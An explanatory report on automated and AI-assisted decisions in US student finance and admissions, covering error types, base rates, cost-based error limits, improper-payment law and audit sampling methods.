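# Human review and acceptable error in automated student finance and admissions decisions

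## Which decisions are automated and what counts as an error

Colleges, student finance agencies and governments use software at most steps between a student's application and the first payment of aid. Much of this software applies fixed rules, such as the formula for calculating a grant from a family's income. Other programs use past cases to estimate how likely an application is to be fraudulent, or what score a human reader would give an essay. Some colleges now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read transcripts and summarise letters.

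An automated decision is an outcome that software produces without a person judging the individual case. Decision support is a score, flag or summary from software that a person uses in deciding. The same program can produce automated decisions at one college and decision support at another, depending on how staff use its output. Either can lead to an adverse decision, which refuses, reduces, delays or reclaims aid, or refuses a place. Either can also be subject to human review, in which a person with the authority and information to change the result examines the individual case. A check by a clerk who sees only a risk score and cannot override it is not human review in this sense.

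### From application to payment

When a student applies to a US four-year college, the college first has to put the student's school record into a form it can compare with others. At Georgia Tech, staff used to type each course on a transfer student's transcript into a database. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that an AI tool was taking over that work so that applicants would learn sooner how many credits they could transfer. The University of Pennsylvania uses AI for similar tasks, including interpreting grading scales and doing a preliminary review of transfer credit. According to Penn Admissions' *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process*, a staff member confirms every outcome before it affects the file, which makes this decision support. Without that confirmation, the credit total would be an automated decision,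 and possibly a lasting one. AACRAO (2026), the association of US registrars and admissions officers, warns that an error in a degree audit (the record of which requirements a student has met) can affect the student for years.

A misread grade does the most damage where a college admits by rule. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, found that 38% of the four-year colleges they surveyed used an institutional formula for at least some applicants, and 35% offered automatic or guaranteed admission to applicants who met criteria set by the state or university system. Both routes can work without AI and without anyone reading the whole file.

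AI mostly still supports decisions about essays rather than making them, at least at the colleges that have discussed their tools. At Virginia Tech, each essay receives one score from a model and one from a person. Gecker also found that Stony Brook was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters, and that Caltech was introducing a chatbot that interviews applicants on video about their research projects, for faculty to review. Admissions staff seem to care a good deal about keeping a person in the process. In *The Algorithm at the Gate*, Gooch and Haviland (2026) asked graduate admissions professionals to rate uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). A first-pass evaluation with human follow-up averaged 2.89, while a decision on the applicant's quality with no further human evaluation averaged 1.54, the lowest rating of any use by graduate programmes.

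Students apply for federal grants and loans by filling in the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). A federal computer system then calculates the Student Aid Index, an estimate of what the family can contribute, and determines whether the student can have a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for undergraduates from poorer families. The Congressional Research Service's *Student Aid Index and Free Application for Federal Student Aid* (2026) explains that the formulas come from statute. This is the most clearly automated decision in the sequence, although a college's aid officer can later adjust the inputs for a student in unusual circumstances.

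The same system compares the student's details with other agencies' records and checks the form for contradictions. Federal Student Aid's *The Application Process*, a chapter of the government's handbook for colleges, gives the example of a dependent student who reports married parents but a family of two. Some of these checks produce a warning that the college must resolve before it pays any aid. Others reject the form, which leaves the student without an index. Since April 2026, the FAFSA has also included an identity-fraud screen that automatically rejects the riskiest applications, though college staff can override it (replace the system's result with a different one).

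Software next selects some applications for verification, in which the college asks for documents to confirm the information on the FAFSA. Under Federal Student Aid's *Verification, Updates, and Corrections*, the college must verify selected students who are to receive need-based federal aid, and it may choose to verify others. The selection is an automated decision, but people examine the documents. Selection alone can hurt a student, because some selected students must prove both their identity and their financial details, and the college cannot pay them any more federal aid for the year until they do.

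Less is public about how colleges award their own scholarship money than about the other decisions. Software could award a scholarship outright if the only condition were a grade average, or it could rank candidates for a committee. It is unclear how often colleges do either, so in September 2026 the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to find out. The chairman's letter also mentions reports that some colleges use AI, or are considering it, for final admissions decisions.

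### How widely colleges use AI

Few colleges used AI to evaluate applicants in the 2024–25 admissions cycle. When Bloem and colleagues surveyed admissions leaders in July 2025, 33% said that their college used AI chatbots, but only 5% used AI to sort and process applications, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them. Another 16% were considering automated scoring. About 270 colleges answered these questions, so 1% is about three colleges.

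Those figures are probably out of date. Virginia Tech began using its essay reader only in the autumn of 2025, and by January 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) described admissions departments across the country turning to AI for essays and transcripts. The University of Southern California, however, rules out AI even for calculating grade averages, according to USC Admission's *Humanizing the Admission Process*. In graduate admissions, 32% of the staff who answered Gooch and Haviland's survey in February 2025 used AI in their jobs at least weekly and 31% never did, though the question covered any use of AI at work.

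Aid offices use AI mainly to write. NASFAA, the national association of aid administrators, surveyed 1,233 staff at 834 institutions for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Aid Offices* (2026). In the previous six months, 54% had used AI for aid work, and 68% of those users had drafted emails or memos with it. Only 5% of users had AI inside the system that manages students' aid. Of all respondents, 41% reported no formal or informal process for reviewing AI-assisted work.

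The surveys covered colleges' use of AI, so they don't measure the automation that reaches the most students. The federal government runs the aid formula, which is ordinary rule-based software, for everyone who completes a FAFSA. The U.S. Department of Education also applies the identity screen to every applicant. A college can therefore truthfully report that it uses no AI even though its students' grants depend on automated federal decisions.

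### Wrongful flags, refusals and awards

A wrongful flag marks a genuine applicant as suspect. A wrongful refusal denies, underpays or delays someone who is entitled to aid or meets the standard for a place. A wrongful award gives aid or a place to someone who does not qualify.

Engineers usually report errors as false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a "yes" from the system when the truth is "no", and a false negative is the reverse. How these errors affect a student depends on the question the system answers. In a fraud check, "yes" means suspected fraud, so a false positive wrongly flags the student. In an eligibility check, "yes" means the student qualifies, so a false positive benefits the student with an award they don't qualify for. A buyer therefore can't interpret a vendor's promise of "few false positives" without knowing what counts as a positive.

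| Task | Automated decision or decision support | "Yes" means | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Support if staff confirm the result, otherwise automated | The course or grade counts | Wrongful award | Wrongful refusal |
| Scoring essays | Usually support | The essay meets the standard | Wrongful award | Wrongful refusal |
| Calculating aid | Automated | The student is entitled | Wrongful award | Wrongful refusal |
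| Checking identity | Automated, with override by staff | Suspected fraud | Wrongful flag | Wrongful award, if the college pays |
| Selecting for investigation | Automated selection, then a human check | The file needs checking | Needless check, or wrongful flag where selection implies suspicion | A mistake stands, in either direction |
| Awarding scholarships | Either | The student meets the criteria | Wrongful award | Wrongful refusal |

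A wrongful flag that holds up a student's grant also counts as a wrongful refusal, because the definition of wrongful refusal includes delay. An agency that counts only final denials will miss these cases.

### Tasks with and without a right answer

The essay row of that table is a problem because nobody can look up whether an essay meets the standard. Income can be checked against tax records. Federal Student Aid treats a family's figures as verified if the tax authority sends them directly to the federal aid system, and otherwise accepts a tax return. A passport can confirm identity, and a population register or a visit can at least test an address.

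Even here, the right answer depends on the quality of the evidence the rules accept. If the family size figure did not come from the tax authority, a signed statement from the student (and a parent, if the student is a dependant) is enough. Tax data also do not distinguish pension withdrawals from transfers between retirement accounts, which should not count as income. Unless someone asks for the paperwork, a family that has only moved its pension can appear to have a higher income than it does.

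The usual benchmark for essays is a human reader, and human readers disagree. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on compulsory units in UK psychology degrees. The correlation between the first marker's scores and the second marker's was only 0.47 in one unit but 0.93 in another, where 1 is perfect correlation. Agreement between people and language models varies even more. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found values from 0.00 to 0.97 on the most common scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of those essays were language-learning exercises, so the range is weak evidence about personal statements. Disagreement also doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. *From Ground Truth to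 Measurement* (2026) separates disagreement caused by an ambiguous item from disagreement that reflects real differences of view.

For tasks like this, error can only mean disagreement, inconsistency or poor prediction. Disagreement with trained readers is easy to count, but it treats the readers' scores as correct. Inconsistency shows error without that assumption. If the same essay gets an 8 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday, at least one score is wrong.

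Testing a score's predictions means checking whether applicants with high scores go on to do well, but the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) gives the example of a lender, which never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A college likewise can count the students it admitted who failed, but not the applicants it refused who would have succeeded. The evidence is therefore weakest on wrongful refusals, where students have the most reason to want it.

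### Base rates and precision

Whether an application is fraudulent has a right answer, at least in principle, so we can calculate the effect of a given error rate. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applications, 3% are fraudulent. This is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the feature being checked for. In this example, the system catches 90% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones.

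Of 10,000 applications, 300 are fraudulent, and the system flags 270 of them. It also flags 194 of the 9,700 genuine ones. Its precision, the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent, is 270 out of 464, or 58%. More than two in five flagged applicants have therefore done nothing wrong. Yet the system's overall accuracy is about 98%, because it classifies 9,776 applications correctly.

Now keep the same software and change only the applicants, so that 30% are fraudulent:

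| | 3% fraudulent | 30% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications that the system flags | 270 | 2,700 |
| Fraudulent applications that it misses | 30 | 300 |
| Genuine applications that it flags | 194 | 140 |
| Precision | 58% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.8% | 95.6% |

Precision rises from 58% to 95% while accuracy falls. In general, with base rate *b*, a share *c* of fraud caught and a share *w* of genuine applicants wrongly flagged:

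precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

At a base rate of 1%, the same system would have a precision of only 31%. A college with little fraud should therefore expect lower precision than a vendor measured at a college with a lot of it. Accuracy is a poor guide for another reason: in the 3% case, a program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate. Whether 194 wrongful flags are too many depends on the error limit, the highest rate of a given error that an institution accepts for a given task.

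### Scattered errors and repeated faults

The arithmetic also doesn't show who the 194 people are. They might have nothing in common, each affected by a different typing error or coincidence. Or they might all live in the same student hostel, and the system might treat a shared address as a sign of a fraud ring. The rate across all genuine applicants is 2% in both cases, but in the second it is 100% for the hostel's residents.

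Scattered errors have to be corrected case by case, but a second reader will often catch them, since two people seldom make the same mistake on the same file. The institution can fix a repeated fault by correcting the rule once and rerunning every file, but somebody has to notice the fault first, which is hard because each result looks normal beside the others. Juan Espinoza, who oversees enrolment at Virginia Tech, praised the college's AI reader to Gecker for its consistency, saying that people get tired and have bad days. That is a real advantage over human readers, but it also means that the AI reader will repeat any fault it has.

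Corsi and colleagues found a fault of this kind in coursework marking. They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. All three models marked too close to the middle of the scale, giving the weakest work higher marks and the strongest work lower marks than the human markers did. Combining the models' marks did not reliably help, because the models shared the error. If a college used a second model to check the first, the two could agree and still underrate its best applicants.

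## Setting an acceptable error rate for each task

Whether 194 wrongful flags are too many depends on what happens to those students and on what the missed fraud would have cost. A needless request for a passport takes an hour of a student's time, while a wrongful refusal of a year's grant may end the student's course. An institution therefore needs a separate error limit for each task. Where the task has a right answer, it can work out a limit from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would cause.

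### The cost rule

Suppose an aid agency puts the probability that an applicant is ineligible at *p*. Let *R* be the cost of a wrongful refusal and *A* the cost of a wrongful award. If the agency refuses, it makes a mistake whenever the applicant is in fact eligible, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*R*. If it pays, the expected cost is *pA*. Refusing is cheaper only when

(1 − *p*)*R* < *pA*

which rearranges to

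*p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*)

As an illustration, suppose a wrongful refusal costs $20,000, because the student loses a year of study, and a wrongful award costs $5,000, the amount of the grant. The threshold is then 20,000 / 25,000, or 0.8, so the agency should refuse only if it is more than 80% sure that the applicant is ineligible. At 70%, the expected cost is $6,000 for refusing and $3,500 for paying, so the agency should pay even though the applicant is probably ineligible.

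The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. A risk score of 80 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of applicants with that score are ineligible, so an agency has to check past cases to find the actual share.

The rule covers one applicant at a time. We can set an error limit for a whole system by comparing the harm from its wrongful refusals with the money it saves. Suppose the college refuses everyone the system flags in the earlier pool of 10,000 applications, of which 3% are fraudulent. The 194 wrongful refusals cost $3.88 million, while stopping the 270 fraudulent applications saves $1.35 million, so the college would do better with no screen.

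With base rate *b* and a share *c* of fraud caught, the screen does more good than harm only if the share *w* of genuine applicants it wrongly refuses satisfies

*w* < (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × *c* × (*A* / *R*)

In this pool the limit is about 0.7% of genuine applicants, or 67 students, and the system's actual rate is 2%. If 30% of applications were fraudulent, the same costs would give a limit of 9.6%, so a college can't simply copy another college's limit, even for the same software and the same grant. At the limit, the screen does exactly as much harm as good, so a college that can cheaply get below it should.

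If a flag instead leads only to a request for identity documents, which costs a genuine student $50 in time and trouble, the 194 wrongful flags cost $9,700 in total, and a 2% rate looks acceptable. The software makes the same errors as before, but the college uses its output differently.

### What moves the limit

Only the ratio of the two costs matters to the threshold. The table varies the starting example, again with illustrative figures.

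| Situation | *R* | *A* | Refuse only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $20,000 | $5,000 | 0.80 |
| The student leaves college for good | $45,000 | $5,000 | 0.90 |
| A $500 bursary, which the student can manage without | $500 | $500 | 0.50 |
| Appeals reverse half of wrongful refusals in time, and the delay costs $1,000 | $10,500 | $5,000 | 0.68 |
| The agency recovers 80% of wrongful awards | $20,000 | $1,000 | 0.95 |
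| A college counts only its own losses | $1,000 | $5,000 | 0.17 |

Quick appeals reduce the harm from a wrongful refusal, but only if they finish before the student has to pay fees or give up a place. If a delay runs past some deadlines, the student loses all of the aid. Under Federal Student Aid's rules, for example, a student who misses the final verification deadline loses the whole year's Pell Grant and must return any of it already received.

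Wrongful awards can sometimes be reversed too. The *Department of Education* entry on the government's payment-accuracy website reports that the Department identified $226 million of overpayments through its recovery work in the latest year and recovered $184 million. This is a reason to pay in doubtful cases. Fraud is a large exception because people who commit it are unlikely to repay, as the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* (2026) points out. For identity fraud, *A* is close to the full amount of the grant. The recovery figures also cover only detected overpayments.

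The last row of the table is probably the most important in practice. A wrongful refusal mostly harms the student and may do very little harm to the institution that makes the decision. US colleges can pay a first instalment of a Pell Grant before they finish verification, but they must cover any overpayment they can't recover. A cautious college will therefore wait for the documents, but a student with rent due may not be able to wait. The cost rule gives a sensible answer only if the institution counts everyone's losses. The institution could also give a student's losses extra weight, since $5,000 matters more to a poor family than to the US Treasury.

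Staff error rates on the same task also matter. If aid officers wrongly refuse 1% of genuine applicants, a limit of 0.7% holds the software to a stricter standard than the people it replaces.

Admissions is different because the number of places is often fixed. Giving a place to an applicant who doesn't meet the standard may take it from one who does, so a wrongful award can include the harm of a wrongful refusal. That moves the threshold towards 0.5 or below. The same is true of a scholarship fund with a fixed budget, but not of Pell Grants, because paying one student does not use up another's entitlement. For essays, there is no fact to be 80% sure about, so the formula is little more than a reminder for a college to consider both kinds of mistake.

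### Limits in US improper-payment law

Numerical limits already exist for federal spending, including student aid. U.S. Congress' *Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019* (2020) defines an improper payment as one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, whether too high or too low. Payments with too little documentation to judge also count towards the total. Improper payments are "significant" if in the previous year they may have exceeded either of two thresholds:

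- $10 million and 1.5% of the programme's spending
- $100 million, whatever the percentage

An agency must publish estimates for any programme at risk of exceeding these thresholds. If an estimate is above them, the agency must also publish a plan to reduce the errors. To comply with the Act, it must report an error rate below 10% for each programme that has an estimate. The Congressional Research Service describes all these figures as current law in June 2026, though several bills would change parts of the system.

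Pell spent $39.9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the $100 million threshold is only 0.25% of its spending, while the 10% threshold would be about $4 billion. In practice, exceeding 10% mainly triggers reports and plans, and the programme can continue making payments. Nineteen programmes exceeded 10% in 2025, and the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, has been at 23% or more for 21 years.

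Student aid is well below it. The latest rates in the *Department of Education* entry are for fiscal 2026:

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pell Grants | 1.07% | 0.35% |
| Direct Loans, the main federal student loans | 0.99% | 0.70% |

The Department credits much of the Pell improvement to income data that now comes directly from the tax authority. It also says that compliance audits found fewer improper payments, which was the main reason the loan rate fell.

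The size of that fall is uncertain. The website's entry for the *Federal Pell Grant Program* gives the 2025 rate a margin of error of plus or minus 1.78 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. *The U.S. Department of Education’s Compliance with Payment Integrity Information Reporting Requirements*, from the Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the Department met all six legal requirements for 2025, but that its estimates for both programmes were unreliable because some of the audits behind them had not picked students at random. Auditors have reported the same problem since fiscal 2019. An agency needs a reliable sample to check whether its error rate is within the limit.

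### Tolerable rates and the $25 rule

Agencies also set themselves a "tolerable rate" of error. The idea comes from the White House budget office. Its acting director at the time, Fairweather (2021), told agencies in *Transmittal of Appendix C to OMB Circular A-123* to consider when further controls would undercut a programme's mission or its management of resources. *Optimizing Payment Integrity Activities* (2021), an optional guide from the Chief Financial Officers Council, sets out a way to calculate this. An agency estimates what it overpays each year, how much of that a new control would prevent, and what the control would cost over several years. If the control costs more than it saves, the agency may tolerate the errors. It may also tolerate errors it cannot prevent, such as those that result from a legal duty to pay before it can check eligibility.

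The Pell programme reported reaching its tolerable rate in 2025, at 1.07%. A year earlier, it had described 2.64% as above the tolerable rate. Like the rule above, this one is based on cost, but agencies use it to decide when to stop paying for more controls. It doesn't directly determine how sure an agency should be before it refuses a particular student.

A much smaller tolerance applies to individual FAFSA forms. When a college verifies a student who receives need-based federal aid, it must submit any change of $25 or more to a dollar amount, and any change at all to other items, such as family size. It can leave a smaller dollar error uncorrected unless it has to submit another correction for that student, in which case it must submit all the corrections, including the small ones. Federal Student Aid still stated this rule in its April 2026 update. For students not selected for verification,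 the test is whether the error would change their Student Aid Index or their eligibility for aid.

The $25 applies to a figure on the form, such as income, so the effect on the grant will usually be even smaller. This tolerance is easy to defend because the possible loss is tiny and can fall on either the student or the government. The government has also tolerated its own errors, declining to reprocess the 2025–26 forms affected by a fault in its handling of assets because of the small sums and the burden on colleges (Federal Student Aid, *Resolution of Asset Logic Issue Affecting 2025-26 and 2026-27 FAFSA forms*, 2025).

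### What a dollar rate leaves out

An improper-payment rate is the percentage of money paid out that was paid improperly. It therefore leaves out cases where an agency wrongly refuses a student and pays nothing.

Suppose 1,000 students are each entitled to $5,000, and the agency pays 900 of them correctly but wrongly refuses the other 100. Its wrongful refusal rate is 10%, but its improper-payment rate is zero. If it instead pays those 100 students $4,000 each, it underpays them by $100,000 in total, out of $4.9 million paid to all students. Its improper-payment rate rises to 2%, even though the 100 students are much better off than if they had received nothing.

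This makes the Pell breakdown for 2025 hard to interpret. The programme estimated $338 million of overpayments and only $6 million of underpayments, but the figures would look the same if the system had also turned away thousands of eligible people. We therefore can't tell from them whether nearly all its mistakes favour students. They also don't measure the accuracy of the federal eligibility software. The main causes of error that year included ineligible colleges or courses, missing notices to students and miscalculations after students withdrew. Another $77 million was "technically improper", meaning the right person received the right amount but somebody broke a procedural rule.

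The official priorities add to the problem. Fairweather told agencies that preventing overpayments should be "the highest priority", and also warned them not to let controls damage the programme's mission. When an agency tightens its checks, its published rate will improve, but that rate doesn't include the students who gave up as a result.

The Chief Financial Officers Council treats underpayments separately, and its method is fairly generous to recipients. It counts both the money that would reach them and the economic activity when they spend it as benefits. It counts their time on paperwork as a cost, which the example values at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Under some assumptions, the tolerable rate of underpayment is zero. But the calculation starts from a percentage of spending, so it misses people who received nothing, and it includes no cost for a student who dropped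 out.

An agency needs to measure wrongful refusals by the share of eligible applicants whom it refused, underpaid or delayed. To do this, it must check some of the refusals as well as the payments.

### A flat 95% standard

In *AI on campus*, an opinion article for the newsletter publisher SmartBrief, Kim argues that any college AI system with an accuracy below 95% deserves a failing grade. If a university handles 50,000 financial aid inquiries a year, 90% accuracy means 5,000 errors and 85% means 7,500. Kim also promotes campus-wide "agentic" AI platforms, which take actions such as updating records, and presents high accuracy as a reason to choose them. Colleges should therefore read the 95% standard as part of a sales argument.

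The arithmetic is right, and the point about scale is good. But by the same arithmetic, 95% accuracy still leaves 2,500 errors, and the article doesn't explain why that is acceptable. Each extra percentage point removes another 500 errors, with no sudden change at 95%.

Kim does suggest one possible basis for a cut-off, which is that at 85% accuracy staff spend more time fixing mistakes than the AI saves. If a person needs five minutes to answer an inquiry, a system with a 15% error rate saves staff time unless the average mistake takes more than 33 minutes to find and fix. At a 5% error rate, the figure is 100 minutes. The break-even point depends on the task, because some mistakes will take that long, especially if they lead to an appeal, but a wrong answer about office hours won't.

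A bigger problem is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, whatever their kind. In a pool of 10,000 applications, 95% accuracy allows 500 errors. At the illustrative costs given earlier, 500 wrongful awards would cost $2.5 million, while 500 wrongful refusals would cost $10 million. The program that flags nobody would also meet the 95% standard, because it is 97% accurate.

The 95% figure is also too lenient for some tasks and meaningless for others. A program that applies the federal aid formula to correct inputs should get essentially every case right, so a 5% failure rate would be unacceptable. For essays, it's unclear what a model would have to match 95% of the time. Kim's own article gives better advice than the headline figure when it recommends different minimums for different levels of risk, with the highest for regulated processes.

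### No worse than staff

A more demanding comparison is with the people who do the job now. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) describe a court choosing among three tools for predicting whether a defendant is dangerous. One is accurate, but its mistakes overstate the risk more often for Black and male defendants. Another spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them. The third does well on both counts but uses more sensitive personal data. They ask whether the choice would look different if judges without any tool were less accurate, more biased and more intrusive than all three.

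It seems clear that a college should judge software's error rate against that of its staff. If it rejects software that wrongly refuses 2% of eligible students, and out of caution goes back to staff who wrongly refuse 4%, it harms students by wrongly refusing twice as many. Where no right answer exists, the college can check whether a model agrees with a trained reader about as often as a second trained reader does. To make these comparisons, the college also has to find out how well its staff perform, which it may never have done.

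Bambauer and Zarsky complain that official AI frameworks require accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without setting minimum levels or priorities. They propose that, where the law sets no clear priority, a system should count as "fair enough" if its developers made its trade-offs deliberately and carefully. This helps a college choosing between imperfect products, though a college could consider a trade-off carefully and still settle it in its own favour.

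"No worse than staff" also needs a definition of "worse". Here is a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are ineligible:

| | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 180 | 270 |
| Wrongful awards | 200 | 20 |
| Total errors | 380 | 290 |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Cost, at $20,000 per refusal and $5,000 per award | $4.6 million | $5.5 million |

The software makes fewer mistakes and passes the 95% test, but it does more harm. A college should therefore compare each kind of error separately, or compare the total harm.

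Even with the right measure, staff can be a poor benchmark. If they are careless or biased, software can match them and still be unacceptable. Software can also have the same error rate as staff but repeat a single fault where staff make scattered mistakes. If officers used to investigate 500 files a year and software now screens 10,000, the same error rate produces twenty times as many wrongful flags. Software can calculate aid almost perfectly, so matching staff accuracy is too low a standard for that task.

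The comparison with current staff is most useful as a minimum standard. There is no obvious case for replacing staff with software that does more harm than they do, and even software that does less may exceed the limit that the costs imply. Another option is to have the software decide the easy cases and send the rest to a person, which adds the cost of review to the calculation.

### Accusing a student of fraud

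Some people will object to the whole approach when the decision is an accusation. If 85 of the 100 applications from the student hostel's address are fraudulent, and the college knows nothing else about them, each has an 85% chance of being fraudulent, which is above the threshold of 0.8. Refusing all 100 wrongs 15 genuine students at a cost of $300,000, while paying all 100 costs $425,000, so the college refuses everyone under the cost rule.

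One of the 15 could reasonably reply that the college only has evidence about what her neighbours did. The case against her would be just as strong if she had filled in every box honestly. On this view, the college needs proof of what a person did before it calls them a fraud, and savings elsewhere can't make up for the lack of it.

The usual reply is that every procedure accepts some errors. Passports can be forged, and officers misread documents. Criminal courts convict some innocent people despite a very high standard of proof. A college that insisted on certainty could never act against anyone and would lose money meant for students to fraud. If the concern is that accusations do special harm, the college can set *R* higher. With *R* at $495,000 against $5,000, it would need to be more than 99% sure before acting.

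That reply answers a demand for zero error, but it doesn't answer the student. Raising the threshold to 99% would protect her only until the college found a hostel with a worse record. She objects to being judged on a hostel's record at all, so stronger evidence of that kind doesn't address her complaint. A forged passport is different because it is evidence about the person who submitted it, and an honest applicant would normally have a real one.

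Fraud also involves intent, which a pattern in the data rarely reveals. Fairweather gives the examples of an applicant who deliberately understates income and one who misreads the form and enters individual instead of household income, and both could enter the same wrong number. Under the same guidance, agencies can count an overpayment as fraud only after a formal process has found it fraudulent.

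The cost rule is a reasonable way to decide which applications to check, and group statistics can legitimately inform that decision. A finding of fraud should rest on evidence about the individual, and the accepted error rate should reflect how often such evidence misleads. A request for documents is not an accusation, but if the college holds the grant until they arrive, a genuine applicant who can't produce them in time loses the money, just as if the college had found fraud.

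## Measuring a system's error rate in use

A vendor's test results come from other applicants in other years, so an institution can't use them to tell whether a system is within its error limit. It has to check a sample of its own decisions and count how many were wrong. How it chooses the sample affects the result, which is why the US Department of Education's auditors objected to payment estimates that were based partly on non-random audits.

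### Drawing a random audit sample

The most reliable method is a random audit sample:

1. The institution lists every case the system handled in a given period, including refusals and applications that students abandoned after a request for documents. It draws files from the list at random, ignoring scores and flags.
2. A member of staff removes the system's result from each file, along with anything that gives it away, such as a letter telling the student that the grant is on hold.
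3. An experienced officer decides the case again under the same rules. The officer can ask for more evidence, because re-reading a wrong income figure only repeats the mistake.
4. Someone compares the two decisions. If they differ, a second officer works out which is right, since the first officer may have made the mistake.
5. The institution counts each kind of error separately, as a share of the cases where that error was possible.

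An officer who knows that the software refused a student may look for reasons to agree, and the audit will then miss the software's mistakes. For essays, the audit can only measure how often the software and a reader agree.

The last step affects how many files the institution needs to audit. Suppose a college audits 1,000 files from the earlier pool of 10,000 applications, of which 3% are fraudulent. A typical sample would contain 970 genuine applications, of which the system flagged 19, and 30 fraudulent ones, of which it missed three. The wrongful flag rate is 19 out of 970, or about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3%. The system missed 10% of the fraud, but this estimate is much less precise because it is based on only 30 cases, and its interval runs from about 3% to 26%.

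The college can draw extra files from groups where it expects mistakes, such as applications that scored just below the threshold for a flag. It must still pick files at random within each group and weight the results. For example, if it audits half of one group, each error it finds there counts as two.

### The rule of three

Sometimes an audit finds no errors at all. That doesn't mean the error rate is zero, but it does put a ceiling on it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random files contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

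*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is the rule of three: if *n* random files contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. So 300 clean files support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. The size of the whole pool hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

Here *n* includes only cases where the error was possible. To support the 0.7% limit on wrongful refusals from the earlier example, the college would need about 430 clean files from genuine applicants. If it finds any errors, the ceiling rises:

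| Errors found | Ceiling with 300 files | Ceiling with 3,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

Good systems will often fail a test that requires a sample with no errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit, but only 22% of samples of 300 files would have no errors. A college that requires an error-free sample may be tempted to keep drawing new samples until one passes, which makes the calculation worthless. It would do better to set a larger sample size in advance and allow some errors. With 3,000 files, it can find up to 20 errors and still support a 1% limit, and the system with the 0.5% rate would pass about 92% of the time.

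### Small groups of applicants

Suppose that 5% of applicants grew up in care. A sample of 300 files will contain about 15 of them. If all 15 decisions are correct, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 20% on the error rate for this group. The rule is less accurate for small samples, and the exact limit is 18%. The college would have evidence for a 1% limit for applicants as a whole, but it could not rule out mistakes in more than one in six decisions about care leavers.

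The overall rate would also give little warning. If the system wrongly refused 10% of care leavers and nobody else, the overall rate would be only 0.5%, and about one in five samples of 15 care leavers would contain no errors.

To support a 1% limit for care leavers, the college needs about 300 error-free files from care leavers. A general sample would have to include 6,000 files to contain that many, so sampling care leavers directly means far fewer files to review. The college can do this only if it records who is a care leaver.

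### Missing outcomes

An agency that investigates only flagged applications will never learn how many fraudulent ones it missed. In the pool of 10,000, it would find 270 fraudulent applications among the 464 it flagged, so it would know its precision. But it would get the same result whether the other 9,536 applications included 30 fraudulent ones or 3,000.

The problem gets worse if the agency trains the next version of its software on those investigations. If the first version flagged student hostels and ignored private flats, the records will show plenty of fraud in hostels and none in flats, whatever the actual rates are. The agency can correct this by investigating some unflagged students at random. Student finance agencies in Norway and the Netherlands have checked random groups of students as well as those their systems selected.

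Random checks of files can't fill the same gap in admissions, because nobody sees how refused applicants would have done. Suppose a college admits 500 of 1,000 applicants and 450 of those admitted graduate. If all 500 refused applicants would also have graduated, the selection did harm despite the 90% graduation rate. Looking only at admitted students can also make a useful score seem useless, because their scores are all high, leaving little variation to compare with their results.

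A college could track how refused applicants do at other colleges, although those colleges have different courses and standards. It could also fill a few places by lottery from applicants just below the cut-off, which would give direct evidence about them but not about applicants much further down. However, each lottery place would go to someone with a lower score at the expense of someone with a higher one. This matters little for a few places if scores near the cut-off barely differ, but a lottery across the whole applicant pool would be hard to justify.

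### Why appeals and overrides understate error

Appeals are easier to count than audit results, but they leave out most errors. If a system wrongly refuses 200 students, 10% of them appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the institution will record ten of the 200 errors, or 5%. Students may not appeal because they don't know the decision was wrong, or because they need the money sooner than an appeal could provide it.

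Lånekassen, the Norwegian State Educational Loan Fund, made nearly 1.6 million decisions in 2019, about 1.4 million of them without a caseworker. According to Lånekassen's *Årsrapport 2019*, its annual report, the appeals board handled 132 cases in the year to September and upheld none. The rule of three can't be used to infer a tiny error rate from this result, because appeals are not a random sample of decisions. Errors can also occur without leading to a successful appeal. The board overturned nothing in 2018 either, but Lånekassen's *Årsrapport 2018* (2019) mentions faults in automated processing that the fund had to correct that year.

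Many complaints also end before they reach the board. Lånekassen's *Årsrapport 2024* reports that the fund answers most complaints by explaining its decision more fully, and many students then go no further. The fund also reverses some decisions itself. Only 163 complaints reached the board in 2024, and the board's figures exclude all those that were dropped or resolved in the student's favour before then.

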